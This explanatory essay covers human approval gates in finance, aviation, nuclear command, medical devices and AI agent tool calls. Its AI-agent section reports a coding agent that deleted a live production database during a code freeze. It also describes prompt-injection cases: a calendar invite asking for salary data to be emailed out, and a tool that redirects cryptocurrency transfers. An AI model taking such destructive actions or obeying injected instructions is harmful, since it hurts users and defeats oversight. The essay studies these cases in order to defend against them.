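# Placing Human Judgment Above Execution in High-Stakes Decision Systems

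## What it means to put judgment above execution

Some systems cannot act until a person or institution approves the action. American police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home, and American nuclear forces need an order from the president to launch. Other systems act on their own and leave people to advise, watch or interrupt. An autopilot, for example, keeps flying the aircraft whether or not the pilot is paying attention. Engineers, lawyers and military planners have worked on this difference for decades under different names. AI developers now face it too, because their software has begun to take actions as well as recommend them.

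Suppose a company's accounting software has prepared a $200,000 transfer to a supplier. In one design, the transfer waits in a queue until the finance manager signs it. In the other, the manager gets a message with the details, and the money leaves in an hour unless the manager objects. Both designs show the manager the same invoice and let the manager stop the payment. They differ only when the manager does nothing, in which case the first design holds the money and the second sends it.

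In this example, *judgment* is deciding whether the payment may happen at all, as distinct from choosing the best bank or day for it. *Execution* is carrying out the payment, and it matters most when nobody can undo it, as when the money has reached a fraudster's account abroad. The finance manager is the *holder* of the judgment, meaning the person, office or body whose authorisation the system requires. The *gate* is the rule that keeps the transfer in the queue. The design with the queue is *default-block* because nothing happens if the holder doesn't respond. The design with the one-hour timer is *default-execute* because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Authorising payment of a forged invoice is a *false approval*. Blocking payment of a genuine invoice, or leaving it in the queue until the supplier gives up, is a *false refusal*.

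The default determines which of these errors an inattentive holder makes. Say thirty transfers go unread in a day and one of them is a fraud. The signature rule delays payment to 29 honest suppliers, while the timer pays all 29 and the fraudster. The signature rule is then the better choice if one fraud costs more than 29 late payments. If a share *b* of the unread proposals is bad, blocking by default does less harm whenever a false approval is more than (1 − *b*)/*b* times as harmful as a false refusal. At one bad proposal in a thousand, it has to be more than 999 times as harmful. That threshold is hard to meet for office expenses but easy to meet for an action that kills people by mistake. The balance can reverse when refusal also does irreversible harm, as when a ship under missile attack waits for an absent officer's consent to fire back.

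### Three tests

A judgment stands above execution when nothing happens if the person making it is silent, no other route leads to execution, and that person can refuse with binding effect. All three conditions are necessary. A rule that payments need the finance manager's signature does little if the treasurer can telephone the bank and send the money anyway, or if the chief executive can pay what the finance manager has refused.

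An advisory committee meets none of these criteria. Under the U.S. Code, federal advisory committees may only give advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and the president or a federal officer makes the decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, convenes such committees to vote on drugs. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed 409 of their meetings from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Sixty new drugs got a negative vote that no later committee vote reversed, and by November 2022 the FDA had approved 20 of them.

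That figure makes the agency look more dismissive than it was. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one, so in many cases new evidence may have arrived before the agency approved a drug its advisers had voted against. A year after the vote, the agency was still withholding approval from 58 of the 66 drugs that had received a negative vote. However, it approved two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the trial results that the advisers had voted to wait for. The FDA also doesn't have to consult its advisers. Committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the agency went on approving drugs without them. The committees have a great deal of influence, since the agency's actions matched their votes 88% of the time, but they can't block anything, so the judgment above execution belongs to the FDA.

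An emergency stop works only if somebody presses it, so it depends on how well people watch the machine, and the record from aviation is poor. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviewed the research and reported that as automation took over, pilots took fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to step in when needed. People who do step in can also fail to override the machine. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew kept trying to land while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb. The autopilot's design at the time did not let pilots overpower it by pushing against the controls, and the crew did not work out that they had to disengage it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

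A search warrant puts judgment above execution more effectively, because the police lack the authority they asked for if the judge refuses or has not answered. Its weakness is that the law allows some searches without a warrant, and police can physically break down a door without a judge's approval.

For a missile launch order, whether human judgment sits above execution depends on whose judgment is in question. If the American president stays silent, there is no presidential order to carry out, and if the president refuses, no adviser can order a launch instead. Whether any other route to a launch exists depends on the coded locks on the weapons and on any authority the president has delegated in advance. A secretary of defense who objects is, for this purpose, only an adviser, because the president has *sole authority*, the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The tests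 therefore apply to a particular person or group and a particular action, rather than to the system as a whole.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons and AI usually describe human involvement by where a person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, defines three positions. With a human *in the loop*, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it can do both without human input. In the payment example, the signature puts a human in the loop, and the timer puts one on the loop.

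The middle category is hard to define, since a person can be "on" the loop with only half a second to react. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. The required judgment concerns how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A commander might exercise it once, when deciding to switch the weapon on, and the weapon could then select several targets without human approval for any of them.

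The directive does contain a gate, but much earlier. A covered system cannot enter formal development until three senior officials approve it, and the military cannot field it until a slightly different group of three approves it again. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

So two people can agree that human judgment must come first and disagree about what it must come before. Diplomats have had the same problem. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states at talks in Geneva that ended on 6 March 2026 pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations diverged sharply over the text. Some military writers treat human command as a temporary stage in a weapon's introduction. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC,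 a NATO-accredited air power centre, treats a human in the loop as mandatory for testing, training and early fielding. A human on the loop may then supervise the weapon as a precaution while it moves toward higher autonomy.

### One step on a ten-step scale

Engineers had a finer vocabulary well before the weapons debate. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation. Most people now cite the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, though the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* had printed much the same list in 1998. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic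 execution". From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it then tells the human.

For the silent finance manager, the scale has one break, between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person acts, whereas from level 6 on, the action happens unless a person intervenes, or happens regardless. This is the change from default-block to default-execute, but on the scale it looks no bigger than the step from several suggestions to one. The National Research Council warned that its levels were relative and qualitative, not a measured dimension. It also advised keeping automation lower for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. For instance, handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable results, while a pilot may be unable to comply with an instruction that the computer has transmitted. The council did not single out level 5 as the place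 to stop.

*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts the scale to weapons and shows the break clearly. At one level, the program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At the next, the program selects a target and attacks unless a human vetoes it within a restricted time.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman called the idea of a single ladder "mind-limiting". On a ladder, more automation always means less human control, but he argued that designers should aim for high levels of both. A gate is one way to achieve both. The accounting software can match the invoice, check the supplier, choose the bank and fill in every field, but it can't send any money without the signature.

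Aviation researchers call the two sides of the break *management by consent* and *management by exception*. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, mostly because pilots wanted to keep control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. The shift for non-critical tasks fits the arithmetic of the two errors well enough. The shifts under time pressure and high workload are more worrying, because emergencies also create both conditions.

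### The LERA proposal

The most explicit recent argument for blocking by default is in *LERA*, a paper by the independent researcher Liu (2026). The acronym stands for Linda Energy Reliability Architecture, though the paper also calls it "Judgment–Governance Architecture". Liu objects that designers of automated systems model goals, optimisation, execution and feedback in detail but give no fixed place to the question of whether the system should act at all.

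Two axioms are meant to provide that place. The first is that execution depends on permission, so a system with every technical means to act still cannot act until the gate has authorised it. In Liu's notation, execution *E* is defined only if the authorisation *G*(*J*) has been satisfied, where *J* is the judgment and *G* the gate. The second axiom is that execution must be a consequence of judgment and not merely follow it in time. If a timer is set to send money regardless, an approval logged a minute beforehand violates this axiom, because the money would have left without it.

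The architecture then separates judgment from enforcement. A layer called LERA-J forms the judgment and may draw on algorithms, rules and people. Its only output is a signal on whether execution may occur, and it cannot act. A gate called LERA-G enforces that signal. Every path to execution runs through the gate and stays blocked until LERA-J sends a valid signal.

Liu argues that three familiar safeguards leave execution possible by default. Human-in-the-loop designs mostly still run if the human does nothing. Under urgency or heavy volume, people bypass approval workflows, downgrade them, or fill in the record afterwards. Safety overrides take effect only after execution has begun.

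Liu is right about overrides, as the emergency stop shows. The criticism of human-in-the-loop designs is much weaker. Under the definition that Human Rights Watch uses, a weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on command, so it blocks by default. Liu's claim is about "most implementations", but the paper surveys none. For the criticism of approval workflows, Liu cites the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but level 5 of that paper's scale is a computer that executes if the human approves, so it already includes the place for judgment that Liu says is missing. Such controls were also already in use. Coded locks have kept American nuclear weapons inert without authorisation since the 1960s, and warrants are centuries older. Liu's remaining complaint is that, in practice, many approvals appear to block execution but staff can bypass them, which is plausible but needs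 data.

Liu's analogy is a circuit breaker, because current cannot flow until the breaker is closed. But a household breaker is normally closed and trips when something goes wrong, so it is more like the emergency stop. A machine that will not start until the operator turns a key would have been a better analogy.

The larger problem is that Liu reports no implementation or experiment, so the gate is "non-bypassable" only by definition. In a software system, some code has to check for the signal, and anyone who can rewrite that code can remove the check, even though Liu insists that LERA-G is not merely an if–else condition in a program. Liu partly concedes this in an appendix, writing that nobody can bypass a structural precondition "without altering the system's architecture itself", but administrators with the right password routinely make such changes.

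Liu also leaves open who judges, calling that a matter of "governance choice". Liu does say that the system cannot supply the judgment itself, and that responsibility for irreversible acts rests with people or institutions that people govern. But Liu states no limit on how much algorithmic analysis LERA-J may use. An arrangement in which a model does all the assessing and an employee only clicks "authorise" would seem to meet these conditions.

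Liu writes that the paper is concerned with whether judgment takes effect, and treats the quality of judgment as a separate problem of optimisation. The only drawback Liu acknowledges is delay, which the paper accepts for the sake of accountability; it does not consider false refusals. An experiment from 25 years earlier suggests how much this leaves out. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or in the way the flight computer carried the instruction out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so approved actions they should have refused. They were most likely to miss the computer's errors of implementation when it did more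 than they expected.

Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, lists what an overseer needs for oversight to be real: authority, competence, time, access to information, and an institution that will back them when they say no. Of these, a gate supplies only some of the authority. Anyone who builds one still has to decide what enforces it, such as a lock, a law or code, and who makes the judgment. Someone also has to find a way to tell whether that person judges each case or approves whatever arrives, because a log of a thousand approvals in a row looks the same either way.

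## Blocking execution until someone authorises it

A gate has to do more than wait for a yes. For the finance manager's signature to control the $200,000 transfer, six things have to happen in order:

1. The accounting software asks for one exact action: this amount, to this account, for this invoice, today. If it asks only to "pay the supplier", the manager's yes covers accounts and amounts that the manager never considered.
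2. The manager authorises it. If the software takes an unanswered request as a yes, the gate has become a timer.
3. The software confirms that the approval came from the manager and ties it to the request. Without the confirmation, anyone who can type the manager's name can approve. Without the tie, a clerk can get a signature on a genuine invoice and then change the account number. Programmers prevent this by having the manager's key sign a digital fingerprint of the whole request, so that changing a single digit invalidates the signature.
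4. Just before the money moves, the gate compares the payment with the one the manager signed. A check in the morning misses a change at noon, a gap that security engineers call "time of check to time of use".
5. The gate unlocks execution by supplying something the payment can't go through without, such as the password to the bank's system. If the accounting software already has that password, it can pay without the gate.
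6. The authorisation expires after one use or at a deadline. Otherwise someone can send the same payment twice, or send it next month when the manager would no longer agree.

A missing step can go unnoticed for years, because when a manager approves a genuine invoice, the right supplier gets paid whether or not anything would have stopped a forged one.

### Rules and locks

The fifth step makes people or software unable to act without approval, rather than only telling them not to. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent still had access to the database during the freeze. Removing its permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze.

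Nuclear forces use codes both to authenticate launch orders and to unlock weapons. A launch order reaches American crews as a coded message, reportedly about 150 characters long. According to Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), it contains authentication codes, which the crew compares with a card from a locked safe, and separate codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. An honest crew can use the card to confirm that the order is genuine, but this check would not physically stop a crew that wanted to launch anyway, so the weapons also require the unlock codes.

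### Permissive action links

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming, so a thief or a mutinous soldier who has the bomb can't set off a nuclear explosion without the code. It doesn't stop anyone from flying the aircraft that carries the bomb. Separate coded systems block the launch of land-based missiles.

The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Later models used electronic codes of four, then six, then twelve digits. Code length matters less than the number of guesses the lock allows. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and someone trying one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. Later PALs lock up after a few wrong codes, and some also disable the weapon. Engineers place parts of the lock deep inside the warhead, so bypassing it requires taking the weapon apart.

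The United States introduced PALs because officials worried about the security of its nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were partly in the hands of allied forces. An unstable allied government might seize one, or Soviet troops might overrun a depot. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs only for the American weapons in Europe. Some officers also worried about their own commanders. General Horace Wade later said that his former superior Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, "could, under certain conditions, launch the force".

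PAL coverage remained incomplete for decades. In 1974 the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, found that a variety of short-range weapons still had no PALs. Missile submarines were the largest exception. Their crews needed strict procedures and several officers acting together to launch, but no code from outside. In 1992 a federal commission recommended a device for submarine missiles so that "it takes a message from an outside source to employ" them, in the words of a Naval Submarine League article. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive. The article classes the device as "use control" rather than a PAL. According to Knight-Boyle, crews did not completely lose the technical ability to launch on their own until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing the device.

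For some 35 years after Kennedy's order, only rules and joint action stopped submarine crews from launching without authority. No crew did so, which is some evidence that good rules can work, though weak evidence, because one failure would have been a catastrophe.

The codes restrain the crews more than they restrain the people above them. The president's code card only verifies the president's identity. The command centre turns the president's decision into a launch order that includes the unlock codes, so at that level the system relies on procedure.

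Locks also protect best before anyone has given an order. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorised any, and that unauthorised launch becomes more likely after a first limited strike. Commanders then need flexibility to adapt, which conflicts with tight control.

### Always and never

In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. For example, keeping warheads in a distant vault helps with "never" but makes it easier for an enemy to destroy them before anyone can use them.

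The American military objected to permissive action links (PALs) because a lock is another part that can break. Suppose a missile works 90 times in 100, and the right code arrives and opens the lock 98 times in 100. The locked missile then works about 88 times in 100. Planners could make up for that with a few more missiles, but extra missiles would not help if a single failure left every weapon locked at once, such as the destruction of the only headquarters with the codes. Officers also disliked losing independence, which is a much weaker objection because limiting their independence was part of the purpose.

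The Navy resisted outside control for years because submarines are hard to reach under water and exist partly to retaliate after an attack has destroyed much else. Putting the unlock code inside the launch order removes most of this objection, since a crew that can't receive the code can't receive the order either. The lock therefore rarely stops a launch that someone has ordered, unless the device breaks. But it does prevent the crew from firing when nobody is left to send an order. Whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone meant to give the crew that authority in advance.

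A president could correctly decide to launch and find the weapons locked, or correctly decide against it and have a crew fire anyway. Better advice to the president would prevent neither failure, because the dilemma concerns the gate between the decision and the launch.

### What a software gate needs

Most gates today are software. In 1972 the computer scientist James Anderson set out what such a gate needs, in a planning study for the US Air Force. He called it a *reference monitor*: the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against a list of what it may use. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

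- It is always invoked, so no attempt goes around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls can't change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The payment gate fails the first requirement if the treasurer can still telephone the bank. It fails the second if the accounting software can edit the list of required approvers. The third requirement is there so that people can establish that the first two hold. If the gate consists of a million lines of code, it may contain an unnoticed way around the check. Liu's LERA paper only asserts the first requirement, but the third requires someone to demonstrate it.

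### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as intense at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The main danger was that the more intense beam would fire with the electron equipment in place, because nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that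 protection.

In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She finished the correction within the about eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. The software moved the turntable for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the treatment she wanted, so she started the beam. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

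The machine executed a different action from the one the operator had authorised, and no independent check compared the two at the moment of firing.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Each time the software repeated a set-up routine, it added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes.

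The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that students could trigger it by editing the settings in odd ways. This only blew fuses and tripped breakers, because the Therac-20's independent hardware interlocks cut the beam. The same fault was fatal on the Therac-25, which had no such interlocks. When AECL eventually repaired the Therac-25, it added hardware, including a circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

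Software can also act as a gate. The Therac-25's checks failed because they were part of the same program as the controls they guarded, so one error could set up a dangerous treatment and let it through. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had also left out software errors. Running the checks in a separate program on a separate computer would have been much safer, though someone would still have had to test that program.

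### Gates for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to *tools*, functions in other software that let it take actions such as reading files, sending emails and making payments. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies details such as an email's recipient and message. A gate can intercept that call before the tool runs.

An agent writes its own requests, often after reading text from strangers. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in that text. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) observes that an agent may request an operation because a tool's description recommends it, a document contains a hidden instruction, or the user asked for it. None of these reasons shows that the agent has authority to carry out the operation.

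Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that an instruction to the model can't serve as the gate. Training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, but something outside the model has to be able to refuse them. Telling an agent to "ask before sending" therefore can't block an unauthorised message by itself.

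*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live tool servers, the programs through which agents reach tools over the internet. About 41% offered tools without checking who was calling. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. These servers fail at the third step, before human approval arises.

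#### Where the check sits

Surapani and colleagues describe six places to put the check. A check near the resource is harder to avoid than one near the model, but it has less information about the task and why the agent is acting.

| Place | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and details of the call | The agent may reach the tool by another route |
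| In the program running the agent | The task and the earlier steps | Works only within that program's framework |
| In a wrapper around the tool | Details such as recipient and amount | Misses hidden side effects |
| At the tool server or gateway | Resource, operation and credentials | May lack the task and the text that influenced the agent |
| In the operating system | Files, network and processes | Can't tell whether an email serves the user's purpose |
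| At the service that acts | Resource and operation | Often knows only whose credentials the agent used |

In the review's worked example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant follows it and tries to look up the salary, then send the email. The gate blocks both calls because the user gave permission only to read the calendar and because the calls came from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise the sentence as an attack.

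A check at the email service alone would do worse. It would find valid credentials and an outside recipient, so it could either block all outside email or let this message through. But a check only in the program running the agent would miss any call that bypassed it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. That is sensible, although each layer adds code that someone has to verify, which makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet.

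#### What the approver authorises

When a call needs a person's approval, Surapani and colleagues would show that person the operation, the destination, the details of the call, the kind of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of the agent's authority. The person could then approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse. People may still click through such a screen carelessly, but it is better than just asking "Allow this action?" because the approval refers to something definite.

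Wei and Xiong go further by tying approval to effects. Permission to "use email" is too broad if the user wants to send one expense summary to Alice. Their gate would hold a set *C* of authorised effects, here disclosing the summary to Alice. Each tool call *c* comes with a declared list κ(*c*) of everything it might do, and the gate allows the call only if everything on the list is in *C*. If a receipt contains the words "also copy finance-bob", the agent may try to email Bob, but disclosing the summary to Bob is not in *C*, so the gate blocks the call.

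Wei and Xiong prove that no unauthorised effect can then occur. If a call's declared list includes all its real effects, and everything on that list falls within *C*, then the real effects fall within *C* too. The first condition is hard to meet because somebody has to certify that the list is complete for software that another company wrote and may change at any time. Wei and Xiong's gate blocks any call without a current certificate, which is safe but would stop a lot of legitimate work until companies produce the certificates.

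Some designs require human approval only in certain cases. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe a system called AgentBound, which is unrelated to Bühler and colleagues' system of the same name. It checks each action against the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does to the target website. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the system applies the strictest result. If an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign that its permissions allow but the owner's rules mark for review, the campaign waits for a person's approval. That person can't approve something the delegated permissions forbid. The paper specifies a benchmark but reports no results yet.

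#### What the measurements show

AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, runs each tool server in an isolated environment and gives it access only to the resources on a permission list. The researchers had a language model write these lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers for review. They report 80.9% accuracy, but 74% of their queries got no answer. Judging by these percentages, the accuracy figure is based on about 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable.

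The researchers' manual check is better evidence. Two of them wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the generated lists matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions the model had left out and 6 were permissions it had added. Most of its mistakes would therefore block legitimate work, which is usually safer than granting too many permissions. Still, 20 of the 48 lists contained at least one disagreement.

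In tests with malicious servers, the system stopped all nine attacks that tried to go outside the permitted files, commands or network addresses, but not attacks that stayed within them. In one, a tool for telling the time carried a hidden instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The wallet tool had permission to make transfers, so the redirected transfer broke no rule. The first of the six steps applies here too, because the authorisation covered a type of access and not an exact payment. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports that even permissions covering a single call can't detect sensitive content sent as ordinary text to an approved destination.

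The closed-off environment added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine, plus a few hundred milliseconds at start-up. An automatic check is therefore fast enough to run on every call. These tests did not measure the time spent waiting for a person, which is far longer.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stronger result from another system, the Open Agent Passport. Checking each call against a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised the checking system. A gate that refused every call would also score zero, so the result means much more alongside the share of legitimate calls that the gate refused. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations should report these false refusals, as well as delay and the burden on approvers.

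#### Withdrawing permission mid-task

A payment takes one step, but an agent may work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo and changes their mind just as a second agent is about to charge $847 to their card. Many systems issue credentials that expire after a set time. That limits the damage, but the credential may still be valid when the user no longer wants the flight. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw the payment authority in the middle of such a task.

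Wei and Xiong propose giving each authorisation a version number. When the user withdraws permission, the number goes up, and the gate refuses new actions under the old version. The system may still be able to cancel an action already under way, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. They would therefore require fresh human approval for effects that nobody can practically reverse, including disclosures, payments and physical movements.

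The always/never dilemma returns here in a milder form. The gate must check a shared record to confirm that an authorisation is still current, and Wei and Xiong require it to refuse if the connection fails. A network fault would therefore stop agents from doing work that their users have properly approved. That is acceptable for a payment that can wait an hour, but less so for an agent that controls a cooling pump. Wei and Xiong specify the design but have not measured it in use.

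### Overrides and administrators

When an approval step can block something urgent, people will want a way around it. Hospitals often let staff "break the glass" on electronic records. A doctor without the usual permission can open a patient's file by giving a reason, and the system logs the access. This exception is justified because waiting for approval could kill an unconscious patient.

But exceptions become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined access logs from a hospital system in 2006 and found that staff used the exception route too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional. Staff often gave standard phrases as reasons, and the log was too large to search for misuse. The Therac-25 had a much cruder override, which let the operator resume treatment after some faults by pressing "P" for proceed. The operator in Tyler did so after an unexplained error message, and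 the machine delivered a second overdose.

An override is a second gate, and whoever can open it is the holder in an emergency, so it needs the same six steps. It should cover a named action, identify the person using it, and expire soon afterwards. When the normal route is working, the override should take more effort than that route, or people will use it to save time. If an override opens automatically when the holder fails to answer, the system executes by default whenever the holder is absent.

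Administrators who can rewrite the gate don't need an override, so in practice they outrank the holder, whatever the organisation chart shows. The assumptions behind the designs for AI agents reflect this. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the signing keys or the checking service. Bühler and colleagues rely on Docker, the software that isolates each server, and on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to meet Anderson's third requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test completely.

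Nuclear locks have had the same problem. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, reported that Strategic Air Command feared the launch codes for its land-based missiles might not be available when needed, so it set them all to eight zeros. According to Blair, launch checklists had crews confirm the zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, but the code could have been set without being used. If Blair was right, the lock worked, but the organisation it was supposed to restrain had made the code worthless.

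The obvious remedy is to require authorisation for changes to the gate itself. Wei and Xiong would have every new declaration of a tool's effects signed and each change recorded in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. They accept that someone who steals a signing key could still approve false declarations until others notice and revoke the key. Adding another gate only shifts the problem to whoever controls it. At some point the protection has to come from the people themselves, often by requiring more than one of them to agree.

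## Two-person rules and other joint approvals

A *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to act together before a step can go ahead. Companies use it for large cheques, and banks use it for vaults. Its best-known use is in the underground launch centres where pairs of US Air Force officers control Minuteman missiles, the country's land-based nuclear missiles.

### Inside a Minuteman launch centre

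Each launch centre has a small safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one, so neither can reach the contents alone. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life*, both officers must unlock the safe and authorise the order before a missile can fire. The locks belong to the crew on duty. A former missileer's account of a shift change, published by the National Park Service, describes the outgoing crew's locks coming off the red box while the officers counted the documents and launch keys.

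When an order arrives, both officers have to agree that its codes match those from the safe. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the next steps at Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota. Each officer put a launch key into a separate console. The commander called out the letters of the code one at a time, and the deputy checked and repeated each one. At the end of the countdown they turned their keys together. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

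Crews now use a different arrangement for the same purpose. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, reports that the crew has to turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands.

The two officers check only whether the launch order is genuine. The president has already decided to launch, so a crew that follows the procedure perfectly can still carry out a terrible order.

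The rule also assumes that both officers are awake. Blair (2015), the former launch officer who described the code of eight zeros, writes that crews slept on duty for years in violation of the rule and that the Air Force ignored the practice. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let officers nap during their shifts. To compensate for the weaker two-person rule, in 1977 it removed the unlock code from the launch centres and had it arrive with the launch order instead. According to the command's official history, which Blair quotes, the aim was to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept".

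### Two votes out of five

When a missile crew turns its keys, it sends a *launch vote*. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch requires votes from two of them. This is a form of *k-of-n approval*, in which at least *k* of *n* authorised parties must approve. Here *k* is 2 and *n* is 5.

The vote stops one crew from launching alone, so a rogue pair of officers would need a second pair in another launch centre, as well as the unlock code. But it also lets several launch centres override one that tries to block an authorised launch, as Wiese explains. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would launch even if six officers refused.

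Any two of the five crews are enough to carry out a launch order, so stopping it takes refusals from four. One officer can withhold a crew's vote by refusing to turn a key. Four officers in four different launch centres could therefore stop the launch, whereas six officers in three centres could not.

Suppose, for illustration, that each crew independently refuses with probability 0.5. The five crews can respond in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. No crew votes to launch in one of these, and exactly one crew does in five. The other 26 contain at least two votes, so the launch goes ahead 26/32 of the time, or about 81%. If each crew refused with probability 0.1, which is still high for officers whom the Air Force selects and trains to carry out genuine orders, the launch would go ahead 99.95% of the time.

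Even a unanimous refusal by the crews might not prevent a launch. At Delta One, the second vote could come from an airborne command centre, in which case only one crew on the ground would have to agree. According to Wiese's article, the missiles can also be set to accept commands from an aircraft even if every crew in the complex has been compromised.

The two-vote threshold is a compromise between preventing unauthorised launches and ensuring that authorised ones can happen. If one vote were enough, a single rogue crew with the code could start a nuclear war. If all five were necessary, an enemy could block retaliation by destroying one launch centre. With a threshold of two, the squadron can lose three centres and still fire. Crews are a strong check on one another under this arrangement, but they have very little power to stop a launch ordered by the president.

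### What a second reviewer adds

The finance manager's job is harder than the launch crew's in one respect, because a genuine request can still be a bad one. Suppose the manager approves 10% of bad payments and refuses 5% of good ones. The company then requires a second signature from an equally accurate manager. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a bad payment 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Both approve a good payment 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so refusals of good payments rise from 5% to 9.75%.

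For every 1,000 payments, ten of them bad, requiring a second signature prevents 0.9 false approvals on average and causes about 47 more false refusals. Leaving aside the second manager's salary, the requirement is worth having if a false approval does more than about 52 times as much harm as a false refusal. Approving a $200,000 fraud easily does that much more harm than delaying an honest supplier's payment by a day, but wrongly approving a $50 expense claim probably doesn't.

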